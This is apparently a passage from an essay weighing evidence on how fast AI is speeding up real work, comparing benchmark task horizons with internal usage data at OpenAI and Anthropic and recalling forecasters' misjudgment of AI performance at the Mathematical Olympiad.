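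Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He writes that their tasks are messier than those on METR's benchmark, and that the tasks AI can complete are far shorter. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

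The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. AI can speed up research a good deal while people still choose the questions and fix the failures, and METR found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant. Employees there said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated the gain, or much of the extra work didn't lead to faster progress. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

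Cautious forecasters have badly underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so that mistake is a better reason to expect surprises in programming than in running a shop. Naam's argument would be much weaker if horizons on real work began to grow as fast as those on benchmarks, and Zvi's would be much weaker if real-work horizons kept falling further behind.
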